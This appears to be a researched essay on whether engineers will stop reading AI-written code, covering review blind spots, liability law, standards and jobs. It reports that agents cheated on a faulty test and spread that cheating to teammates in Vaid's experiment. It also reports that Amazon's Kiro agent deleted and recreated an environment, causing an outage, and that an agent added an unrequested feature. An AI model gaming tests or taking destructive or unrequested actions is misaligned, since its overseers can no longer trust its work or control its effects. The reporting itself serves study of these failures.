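Several reviewers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 30% of the faults in an agent's code. If their misses are independent, only 9% of the faults get past two reviewers, and about 0.2% get past five. If all five miss the same faults, 30% still get through.

Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. If a model has wrongly learned that years ending in 00 are never leap years, it may write the faulty function, write a test that expects the wrong answer for 2000, and approve both on review. Voting could make things worse. If one agent flagged the error but four others had learned the same wrong rule, the four would vote to discard the finding as a false alarm.

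No one knows how often this happens. Monperrus lists it as another open question and suggests using models from different companies. The four review products rarely flagged the same places, and the radare2 bugs turned up after an OpenAI tool had been through the code. These results are encouraging because they show that one system can find what another missed, but they can't reveal bugs that every system missed.

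Agents can also lead each other to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

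In one experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this didn't stop other agents from learning to cheat. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's records, 59 cheated themselves, although the record almost always marked the cheat as rejected.

This experiment shows that a team can't treat its agents' failures as independent if the agents read one another's work, as coding agents normally do when they open a shared program. If one bad change goes undetected, agents could imitate it in many others. But the experiment didn't test for shared blind spots. The reviewer knew what to look for because the cheat broke a written rule, whereas the leap-year mistake breaks a rule that both agents have got wrong.

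The problem is at least partly fixable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings helped with other agents. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one honest agent posted a warning and 2 after a second warning. A team could also hide rejected code from its agents.

People have shared blind spots too. Human engineers missed all the bugs behind Anthropic's incidents, and the 385 developers in the experiment accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. But human readers probably make different mistakes from the model's. They may also know things that never reached the specification, such as which customer has records going back to 2000. Osmani notes that a model rarely points out a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

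A team could measure that advantage by planting known faults in a few hundred agent-written changes, giving them to both its AI reviewers and its engineers, and counting the faults that only the engineers find. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the team should also include bugs from its own past incidents. If the engineers find almost nothing that the AI reviewers missed, the team has little reason to keep paying them to read for bugs.

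## Would people keep reading code even if the gains did not slow?

People would probably stop reading the code of most software. Teams would still need to understand a shared program and answer for what it does, but they could meet much of that need by reading specifications, test results and explanations instead. The main exceptions are programs whose failures can kill people or cost a fortune. Regulators, customers or the company itself may want a person to read that code however good the agents become.

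### Programmers have stopped reading before

A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run, which programmers can inspect in a readable form called assembly. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) recalls older colleagues who checked the assembly at first but stopped once they trusted the compiler. A few experts still tune assembly by hand, for example to make games run faster on a console. Almost all other programmers ignore it, and Dash thinks they may come to ignore source code too.

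The developer Steven Troughton-Smith is more certain. He expects people to stop reviewing AI-written code whatever happens to the AI industry. *Read The Code (Sometimes)* (Fabisevich, 2026) quotes him as saying that "these agents are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming".

Fabisevich largely agrees and describes building a retirement planner with his wife, Colleen, who can't program. Colleen noticed that the planner never let them retire before 2040, even if they won the lottery. Instead of opening the code, they asked the model what it had assumed. It listed 15 assumptions, including that they wouldn't want to retire before 2040.

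This error was easy to spot because a lottery win should bring retirement forward. If the model had used a rate of economic growth that was slightly too high, the dates would have looked believable, and Colleen might never have asked. Fabisevich still often reads the code of Plinky, the app that provides his income.

### What compilers have and agents lack

Critics of the compiler analogy often point out that a compiler's output is predictable. An agent given the same request twice will probably write different code, and Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) notes that a model update can change the result even with randomness turned off.

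*Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a programmer's blog post, makes a good case that it matters little whether a tool gives the same output every time. If a compiler chose at random where to keep each value in the processor, its output would vary from run to run but still do what the source code required. A language model could give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

According to the post, the real difference between a compiler and a coding agent is the input. Programming languages have semantics, rules that fix what each piece of code means. Java's fill 892 pages. If a compiled program breaks those rules, the compiler has a bug that its makers can fix. A request in English has no such rules, so even a perfect agent has to fill in whatever the request leaves out.

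Suppose a company asks an agent to block customers under 18. A customer born on 29 February turns 18 in a year without that date, so the birthday could count as 28 February or 1 March, and legal systems differ on which. A compiler doesn't have to choose, because the source code already determines the answer. An agent has to pick a date or ask, and if it picks without telling the team, they may not learn that there was a choice.

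| How agents differ from compilers | Would better agents remove the difference? |
|---|---|
| The same request can produce different code | Not necessarily, but variation does no harm if every version is right |
| They make mistakes even when a request is clear | Mostly, if their abilities keep improving |
| They have to fill gaps in the request | Partly. They can guess better and ask more often, but someone still has to decide |
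| No rulebook determines whether the result is right | No. Someone has to write down what each program should do |

Trust in compilers also grew because so many programmers used the same few. When one person found a fault, the makers could fix it for everyone. An age check written by an agent may exist in only one company's program, so nobody else will find its faults.

When programmers stopped reading assembly, they still read source code, which specified exactly what the program would do. A team that stops reading source code needs something else that does this. Verraes (2026), in *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, reports that about 60 industry leaders at a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks differed on what they treated as the authoritative record of what a program does. Some still used the code. Others had moved to specifications, and a few of them discarded and regenerated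 the code whenever an agent had trouble changing it. Verraes is wary of that practice because each new version needs checking again, including for security and speed.

Writing an exact specification takes some of the same care as programming. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a test that runs a sorting function on thousands of random lists and checks that each number in the result is no larger than the next. This rules out many wrong programs, but a function that always returned an empty list would pass, so the team also needs to check that the result contains the same numbers as the original list. An engineer could notice this gap by reading the test, without seeing the sorting code.

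### Reading to keep a shared picture

People who decide how to change a program need to understand it, even if it has no faults. Ronacher (2026) argues in *The Tower Keeps Rising* that engineers used to maintain this understanding almost by accident, by reading code. An engineer who wanted to change how a colleague's part of the program stored data usually had to read the colleague's code and ask questions. Both then found out whether they still understood the system the same way.

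One engineer can have agents add a new login method while another has them rebuild the database, and neither has to read the other's code or talk to the other. Each change may be reasonable, but the engineers gradually lose their shared understanding of the program. They may not notice, because nothing fails right away. Ronacher's title refers to the Tower of Babel, but in his version the builders keep building after they stop understanding one another.

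*What Is Code Review For?* supports this view by pointing out that most teams let almost anyone review code after a few weeks in the job. If teams wanted review mainly to catch bugs, they would leave it to their most experienced and careful engineers, so the practice suggests that they value review as a social activity. The inference is only moderately strong, since teams may let juniors review because senior engineers are too busy.

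Ewerlöf (2026) writes in *Coding is NOT solved*, "You cannot be responsible for what you don’t understand." An AI system can't pay a fine or go to prison, so a person has to answer for its work, and Ewerlöf thinks that person must understand the code well enough to fix it when the AI fails. He names four cases in which nobody needs to read the code: prototypes, personal software, throwaway automation whose results are easy to check, and cyber attacks, where the attacker wants to cause damage. He argues that most of the software that companies pay engineers to build is in fields such as healthcare, finance and aviation, where mistakes do too much harm.

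That last step is hasty, because a bank also has low-stakes software such as staff directories and holiday calendars. Ewerlöf partly concedes this by adding that the right amount of reading also depends on how many people a failure would affect, how far it could spread and how soon the team would notice.

People also routinely answer for things they haven't read. A director of engineering may be responsible for millions of lines of code and rely on others to explain them. Under full delegation, though, none of these people would have read the code, and the final explanation would come from an agent. *I still care about the code* suggests testing whether engineers would accept this by asking if they would release a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines they hadn't read, knowing they would be called at night if the program failed. The writer would at least want to keep track of the tests.

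#### Can something else carry the understanding?

Willison replies that engineers need to be able to verify confidently that an agent made the right change, and that reading every line was never the most effective way to do so. The Claude Code team similarly calls human reading an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. Both replies are about finding faults, so they don't fully answer Ronacher, because a team could verify every change even if no two of its engineers agreed on how the system works.

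A fuller answer would be to share the understanding on purpose. Before an agent changes how the program stores data, it could send the engineer responsible for that part a half-page explanation and wait for a reply. Two engineers could agree on a specification before either asks for code. Explanations would then also reach people who hadn't thought to ask.

Engineers don't always need to read the code to find out that an agent's explanation is wrong. If the agent says a shop's program refuses refunds after 90 days, they can request one on day 91 in a test copy. Running the program is less useful for checking why an earlier team chose 90 days or how hard the rule would be to change. The code may not contain the reason either, unless someone wrote it in a comment.

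The understanding argument therefore gives engineers a strong reason to keep reading and talking about their system, but a weaker reason to read its code. The argument should also weaken as agents improve and give better explanations. Ronacher doesn't seem to want people to read all the code either. *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (2026), his talk with Poncela Cubeiro, recommends setting clear boundaries between parts of a program, automating what a machine can check and focusing human review where speed creates risk.

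### Does the law require a human reader?

Lawyers have begun to ask who is responsible when nobody has read the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that existing legal frameworks "assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work." It examines StrongDM, whose AI team forbids human code review. If the company's security software failed because of a mistake no person saw, the blame could fall on the three engineers who designed the process, the company that made the AI model or the company that sold the product.

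It also finds that customers have no good way to judge such software. A vendor can truthfully explain that agents wrote the code and other agents tested it, but no industry standard defines a good enough test score and no audit method covers the process. Insurers have no category for it either. A cautious customer or insurer could therefore demand human review by contract, even where no law requires it. The analysis also suggests that a confident vendor could instead offer a warranty based on its test results, though nobody has done so yet.

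#### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union has largely settled who pays, at least for harm to consumers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer includes any company that sells the product under its own name, so a company can't avoid liability just because an agent wrote the code.

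The directive's main articles on liability don't require human code review. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, however the company made it, so having engineers read a faulty program doesn't reduce the company's liability. The directive makes failures more expensive, so by the earlier break-even rule, reading is worthwhile for more code, but so is every other check that works.

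Some of the details do favour companies that understand their programs:

- **Evidence.** A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity.** If a program is so complex that a claimant has excessive difficulty proving the case, showing that a defect is likely can be enough. The company then has to prove otherwise, which is hard if nobody there knows how the program works.
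- **Undiscoverable defects.** A company can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The leap-year bug would fail this test, because anyone who knows the calendar could find it.

After an accident, an engineer could do the reading these rules encourage, or an agent could prepare the explanation. The rules leave out much of the harm that business software causes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, or loss of data they don't use for work. A shop that lost a day's sales because of a faulty payment system would have to rely on its contract or other laws. The directive probably wouldn't cover most failures of StrongDM's product either, because its customers are companies.

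Progress on national laws was still uneven days before the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws and that twelve other countries had drafts. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

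The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022, but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for the rules to be revived, while centre-right members argued that existing law was enough. The dispute is about whether AI companies should be liable for harm their models cause, so even if the rules were revived, they wouldn't necessarily require anyone to read code.

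#### Industry standards

Industry standards come closer to requiring that a person read the code, but they often allow automated review instead. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS (2022), the security standard for companies that handle card payments, requires them to review custom software before release, either manually or automatically. If the review is manual, someone other than the author has to do it and management has to approve the result.

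Aviation is stricter. DO-178C (2011), the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to review or analyse the source code. When a failure could be catastrophic, someone other than the developer must normally do some of those checks. A tool can replace that person, but the developer must first show that it is dependable, which would be difficult with a language model.

IEC 62304, a standard for medical-device software last amended in 2015, is more flexible. For all but the lowest-risk software, manufacturers must set acceptance criteria for each unit of code and verify that the code meets them, but they can choose how. An automated check with good records could satisfy much of this requirement, though a regulator might still want to know why the manufacturer trusts the check.

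### When companies put people back

A company may also bring back human checks after an expensive failure, even if the law doesn't require them. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. The company reportedly lost 120,000 orders in one and 6.3 million in another, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. It then planned 90 days of stricter reviews, extra approvals and more documentation for changes to about 335 critical systems. NDTV reports that each change needed two reviews.

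How far AI caused the outages is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Amazon denies introducing that rule. The company says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

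By Amazon's account, it was adding human checks after failures of its most critical systems, not retreating from AI-written code. The checks were temporary, and the reports came too early to show whether they worked. Still, after a failure lost it millions of orders, a large company chose to slow down changes to its most important systems.

More code review wouldn't prevent every failure that involves an agent. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) describes an earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business. Engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which took one system down for 13 hours. Orosz blames the engineers for not setting limits on the agent. Those limits could have prevented the damage, but someone reading the program's code would have had no reason to expect it.

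### Keeping a way back

Verraes recommends building systems that people could take over again. AI companies will need to recover the money they are losing, which could make agents too expensive for most businesses. Governments could also restrict agents. Verraes would therefore keep thorough tests, clear boundaries between parts of the program and well-written code, even if agents don't need them.

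He presents this as a choice with unequal risks. A team that maintains its code can easily drop the tools for doing so if good code turns out not to matter, but a team that neglects its code faces a major repair if it does. The comparison leaves out what the careful team spends in the meantime and any customers it loses to faster rivals. But agents can do much of the tidying themselves by working through the problems that conventional tools flag.

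This hedge requires code that people could read, which takes less effort than having them read it. But nobody can be sure the hedge would work without trying it. Every few months, a team could have an engineer make a small change without an agent and record how long it took. If the time rose from a day to two weeks, the team would be losing its ability to go back to working without agents. The test would also show whether the engineers could still read code well.

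The risk of high prices may be smaller than Verraes fears, since a company can run a model with freely downloadable weights on its own machines. Dash recommends this for some tasks, although in February he didn't think such models could yet handle all the work on a substantial program.

Verraes also gives a reason people might have to read code in emergencies. As the number of changes grows, total failures can rise even if each change is safer. Agents could fix the easy failures, leaving people the hardest and most damaging ones. If agents kept improving, they would take over more of those too, but a company might still want someone who could read the code when the agents got stuck.

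### Which software would people still read?

The table gives a rough forecast of what happens if agents keep improving at today's pace. The forecast is a judgement based on the evidence above and is least certain in the middle rows.

| Kind of software | Reasons to read that would remain | Likely practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, personal tools and throwaway scripts | Curiosity | Nobody reads the code |
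| Internal business tools and ordinary websites | Shared understanding of the system | People read specifications and tests, and rarely open the code |
| Consumer products that could injure people or destroy their data | Liability for any defect, and the need to explain the program in court | People read the dangerous parts as long as they find faults that other checks miss |
| Payment and checkout systems | Review standards, customers' contracts and the cost of an outage | Machines do most reviews, and people approve the riskiest changes |
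| Aircraft controls and the most critical medical devices | Independent checks and regulators' caution | People keep reading until regulators accept a substitute |

Parts of the same program can belong in different rows. A bank's app might have a page for choosing a colour scheme and a function that transfers money, and its engineers could stop reading the colour scheme code years before they stopped reading the transfer code. They would need a firm boundary between the two so that a change to the colours couldn't affect transfers, and someone would have to check that the boundary held.

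## What would happen to the profession if nobody read code?

Engineers would still decide what to build, specify it, design the checks and answer for failures. Their number would fall if each engineer's output grew faster than demand for software. Beginners would lose much of the practice that now turns them into experts, which would matter most if AI progress stalled after people had stopped reading code.

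### The work that would remain

Suppose an online shop wants to let people return gifts without a receipt. Someone has to decide whether to give refunds in cash or store credit and how much fraud to tolerate, then write the rules, including what happens if the buyer has already had a refund. They then have to test the software, for example by trying to return the same gift twice. If the shop pays out twice anyway, someone has to stop the payments, deal with the customers and work out which test was missing. People can do all of this without opening the code, although engineers have so far relied on reading it to do these jobs well.

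Some teams already work roughly this way. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), an account of a June retreat in Switzerland for senior technologists, describes pairs and trios that supervise many agents. One participant would outsource everything except "the acceptance criteria", the conditions a program must meet before the team accepts it.

Thoughtworks contrasts two teams that had both handed the coding to agents. On one, a product manager and a designer produced features on their own while the engineer cleaned up after them. That team was very productive, but its leaders saw "a disaster in the making" because people had stopped working together. The other team worked out the specifications, tests and design together before the agents started. An engineer on the second team might read just as little code but would know why the program worked as it did.

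These new roles are still a small part of the job at Microsoft. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers there about what AI let them do. Of these, 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 12.4% described new work such as directing agents.

The programmer Edward Yang coached junior engineers who found that agents made them read more code than before, and who wanted to get better at reading it. In *Read Less, Steer More*, he tells them to treat the agent as a very fast typist instead, by telling it exactly how they want the code to look and making it justify anything odd. Code is easier to read when the reader has directed every step of writing it.

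Edward Yang tells beginners to spend some time reading every edit as the agent makes it, so that they learn what agents do. If they delegated all their coding to agents, they would skip that stage.

### Would AI replace the engineers too?

In June 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in Normal Tech's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that no level of AI capability will trigger mass layoffs. They divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. Agents have greatly sped up execution, but people still have to choose what to build and answer for what they deliver. To do either well, they need to understand the program and the business.

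Narayanan and Kapoor found other explanations for every layoff they examined that had been attributed to AI. Block cut 4,000 jobs and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies whether automation contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs.

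This is good evidence against AI-driven mass layoffs so far, but we can infer little from it about hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies usually adjust by hiring more slowly. They cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that American software employment is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. If that gap lasted ten years, the profession would be about a quarter smaller than it would have been without AI.

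Full delegation would also weaken their argument. They claim that deciding and delivering are hard to automate for reasons other than AI's limited ability, yet one of their reasons for keeping people in delivery is that today's agents are too unreliable. If agents became reliable, the remaining barrier would be society's choice to hold people accountable. That would preserve some jobs, but perhaps not many, because one person can be accountable for a lot of software. At StrongDM, for example, three engineers designed the process that replaced human code review.

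The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that the occupation will last another decade. In *I don't know if my job will still exist in ten years* (Goedecke, 2026), he considers the hope that cheaper software will create more work for engineers. He thinks this would require agents to plateau at a level where they could write plenty of code but not maintain it. In his experience, they are quickly getting better at maintenance too. He expects junior and mid-level engineers to suffer first, because senior engineers already spend much of their time directing other people's work.

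Goedecke is probably right that agents will take over most maintenance if they keep improving. But he is too quick to conclude that the occupation will end, because an agent that maintains a shop's refund system perfectly still can't decide what the refund policy should be. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, can't assume that enough work of this kind will remain to employ everyone.

The number of engineers needed would depend largely on demand for software. If each engineer could deliver twice as much software and customers wanted 80% more, the work would require 10% fewer engineers. If customers wanted 150% more, it would require 25% more engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to outgrow productivity because companies could still turn a huge number of manual processes into software.

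### Where does the extra code go?

So far, agents have increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

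Most of the gain from AI coding assistants may disappear before code review. Quartz (2026) reports that conversational assistants raised the number of lines written by 741%, the amount of code submitted for review by 65% and releases by 20%. The drop from 8.4 times as many lines written to 1.65 times as much code submitted is a factor of five, while the drop from submissions to releases is a factor of only 1.4. If abolishing review let releases grow as much as submissions, there would be about 38% more releases, a useful gain but far smaller than the eightfold growth in lines written.

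Some of those lines had little value. Agents can write a lot of code for a small feature, and developers throw much of it away. In a set of open-source sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44% of the code agents produced ended up in commits. Developers may also have read and rejected some code before submitting the rest, so the first drop could include code that someone read.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A low value means that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula with this elasticity is

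R = [w × C^(−3) + (1 − w) × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Here R is the number of releases, C is coding activity and H is the human work around it, each relative to its level before AI. With the weight w set to 0.57, a 180% rise in coding with no extra human work gives 30% more releases, which matches the study. Even unlimited coding would then give only about a third more releases than before AI. If the human work also doubled, the 180% rise would give 2.3 times as many releases. The illustration is rough because commits are an imperfect measure of coding, but it shows why giving up reading could matter more than making agents faster, since it would free human time for the other work.

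Deciding what to build looks like the next bottleneck. Thoughtworks reports that some teams now separately track how long they take to produce code and how long they wait for decisions. They produce code much faster, but the whole process takes as long as before because people haven't settled what they want.

Users could be the bottleneck after that. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. This is a bad sign for consumer demand, because people have limited time for apps. The finding is weaker evidence about business software, where a program can be valuable even if only five employees use it.

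### What the job figures show

Young developers are already doing worse in the job market than experienced ones. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings rose by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among younger developers fell by 20%. CareerForce, Minnesota's careers service, cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that new graduates make up 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, down from 15% before the pandemic.

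The United States also has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs overall than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers suspect AI but warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

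According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the main white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022. Coding agents arrived in early 2025, so they can't have started the decline. Rising interest rates and earlier overhiring fit the late 2022 start much better.

The age gap is harder to explain without AI, though not impossible. A hiring freeze hurts beginners most, whatever its cause, because experienced staff already have jobs. But if a freeze were the only cause, beginners should recover along with job listings, and senior roles have led the recovery instead. Irwin and Brown also report that the entry-level share of job postings is 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI heavily, but has barely changed across the economy. This suggests that AI is contributing to the gap, but the effect is small.

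Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers that appears to show entry-level hiring rising. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% hired more entry-level workers in 2025 and 13% hired fewer. However, the survey covered many industries and counted employers rather than jobs. If fifty small firms each hired one more beginner and one technology company hired 500 fewer, most employers would report an increase even though total hiring fell.

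Students seem pessimistic about the profession. Enrolment in American computing programmes fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, so a general decline in college enrolment can't explain the drop. Graduate computing enrolment fell by 10.4%, but The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists new limits on federal graduate loans among the pressures on enrolment, so AI may explain less of that drop.

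The fall also follows a long boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that computer-science enrolment at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 a year later, still almost twice the 2015 figure. Enrolment reflects what students expect rather than what agents can do, but it still affects the later supply of junior developers. A student who chooses nursing over computing in 2026 won't be a junior developer in 2030, even if companies want one by then.

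### Learning without the practice

At the Swiss retreat, people in at least six sessions worried about how juniors would learn. If agents do the simple tasks and senior engineers work only with agents, beginners never struggle with real code. Mei Nagappan of the University of Waterloo calls the fall in junior hiring very short-sighted, because companies will still need experienced developers in ten years (Waterloo's *Is software engineering dead?*).

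The findings of an earlier Thoughtworks retreat, in February, were more hopeful about juniors. Quoted by Willison (2026), they describe juniors as better with AI tools than senior engineers because juniors have fewer old habits to unlearn. The greater concern was mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. Both worries could be justified, since an engineer can be good at directing an agent without being able to tell when it is wrong.

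The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic, in which 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them (Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*). One group could use an AI assistant and the other couldn't. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, Anthropic reports, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

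Participants' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. InfoQ reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the participants chose how to use it, so the more capable ones may simply have asked more questions. The group without AI ran into more errors, and The Decoder notes that this apparently helped them understand the library.

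The experiment measured how well people learned one new tool in a single sitting, so it can't show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or whether beginners would catch up over a year. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves immediate results but leaves people no better, or worse, at working without it. It adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

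A later study suggests why employers might not notice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with qualifying rounds letting through people who use AI alongside practice and stopping those who use it instead of practice. Both kinds of user can submit equally good work on an open site, and an employer who looks only at what applicants have built with an agent would also struggle to tell them apart.

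AI can also teach well if it is designed to. In an experiment in *AI Cosmos* (2026), people learned more from a purpose-built AI learning environment than from an ordinary assistant, by about half a standard deviation (95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). Companies are also trying human-led training. Thoughtworks describes sessions in which a senior engineer leads the design discussion while juniors instruct the agent, and exercises in which trainees work without AI and explain their reasoning. These take time away from shipping software, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

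### Fewer incidents, harder incidents

Engineers also learn how a system works by repairing it. Suppose a team of ten handles 40 incidents a year, or four per engineer. If agents take over the easiest 90%, four remain for the whole team, and each engineer handles one about every two and a half years. Those four will also be the ones the agents couldn't solve. InfoQ (2026) calls this the "Leftover Principle".

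The consultancy Great Circle (2026) describes how a serious incident could get worse if engineers no longer read the code. An engineer who worked on a service last week may notice something odd that one who hasn't touched it for a year would miss. If an AI also summarises the discussion and analyses the logs during the incident, the engineer has even fewer chances to understand what is happening.

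Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports from the Swiss retreat that agents find anomalies much faster when they have good data about a running system, and can help operations staff understand what its code does. But participants thought many people overestimated agents' ability to resolve incidents, which often involve surprises. After an agent added a feature without being asked, one team spent three days trying to find out who had requested it and whether anyone wanted to keep it.

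### If progress stalled after people stopped reading

The first engineers to stop reading code would have spent years reading it. They could write a good specification, or sense that an agent's explanation was wrong, partly because they knew what usually goes wrong in code. InfoQ quotes an old warning about automation that people who once did a job by hand can supervise the machines that replace them, but later generations won't have those skills. Full delegation could therefore work well for ten years and then get worse, even if the agents stayed the same.

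If agents became reliable enough, it wouldn't matter that nobody read code, just as it rarely matters that few programmers can read assembly. It would matter if progress stopped after companies had given up reading code but before agents could fix their own worst mistakes.

The table uses invented rates to show how a company's position might change. Each year, 5% of its experienced code readers leave and nobody replaces them, while the amount of code in use grows by 30%.

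| Years since reading stopped | Experienced readers left | Code in use | Code per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 77 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 60 | 14 times | 23 times |

After five years, the growth in code would have done much more damage than the loss of people. Most of that code would also be new to everyone.

The company wouldn't have to read all of it, though. Agents that had improved a lot before the stall would make few mistakes, so reading would be worthwhile only for code that could cause very large losses. If that were 5% of the code, each remaining reader would have about a quarter as much to read as before.

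But the reading would be slow at first. In METR's tests, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a program's maintainers to do the same tasks. If reading slowed down as much, even that small share would take each reader 1.2 to 4.3 times as many hours as all the reading they used to do. The hours would fall as they got to know the program.

How quickly the skill returned would depend on who was relearning it. Experienced engineers might need only months, though the evidence is anecdotal. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a senior engineer who had relied on agents for less than a year and went back to writing most code by hand after agent-written features twice crashed his company's product. But one of Newport's readers could no longer do the job after six months of working through a chatbot and had to relearn how to plan and work, a problem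 the reader partly attributes to ADHD.

Reading code alone may not be enough to rebuild an understanding of a program. Another of Newport's readers, a former manager who had returned to engineering, spent several days reviewing an agent's fix for a difficult bug. The fix passed a strict review by colleagues, but a week later the engineer could barely explain it. If that experience is common, companies would need people to write some code again as well as read it.

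Training new experts would take much longer. A student who started a four-year degree in the year of the stall would still need experience after graduating. According to Thoughtworks, engineers with seven to ten years in the profession have spent about a decade mastering skills at which models are now often better. AI tutors might shorten the training, but companies would also need experienced people to supervise the beginners, and those people would be busy with the backlog.

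The labour market would offer some protection. Goedecke expects that if companies stop hiring too early, they will compete for the few senior engineers who can manage their sprawling AI-written programs. High salaries would draw students back to computing and former engineers out of other jobs. Companies do risk stopping too early. In a survey of over 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI they were already using.

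A company could spend much less on keeping its engineers able to read code than on rebuilding that skill later. Reading and changing code without an agent for one working day a month would take about 5% of each engineer's time. Training beginners costs more, and a rival can hire them as soon as they become useful. Each company therefore has a reason to let others do the training, even if all of them would need those engineers after AI progress stalled.
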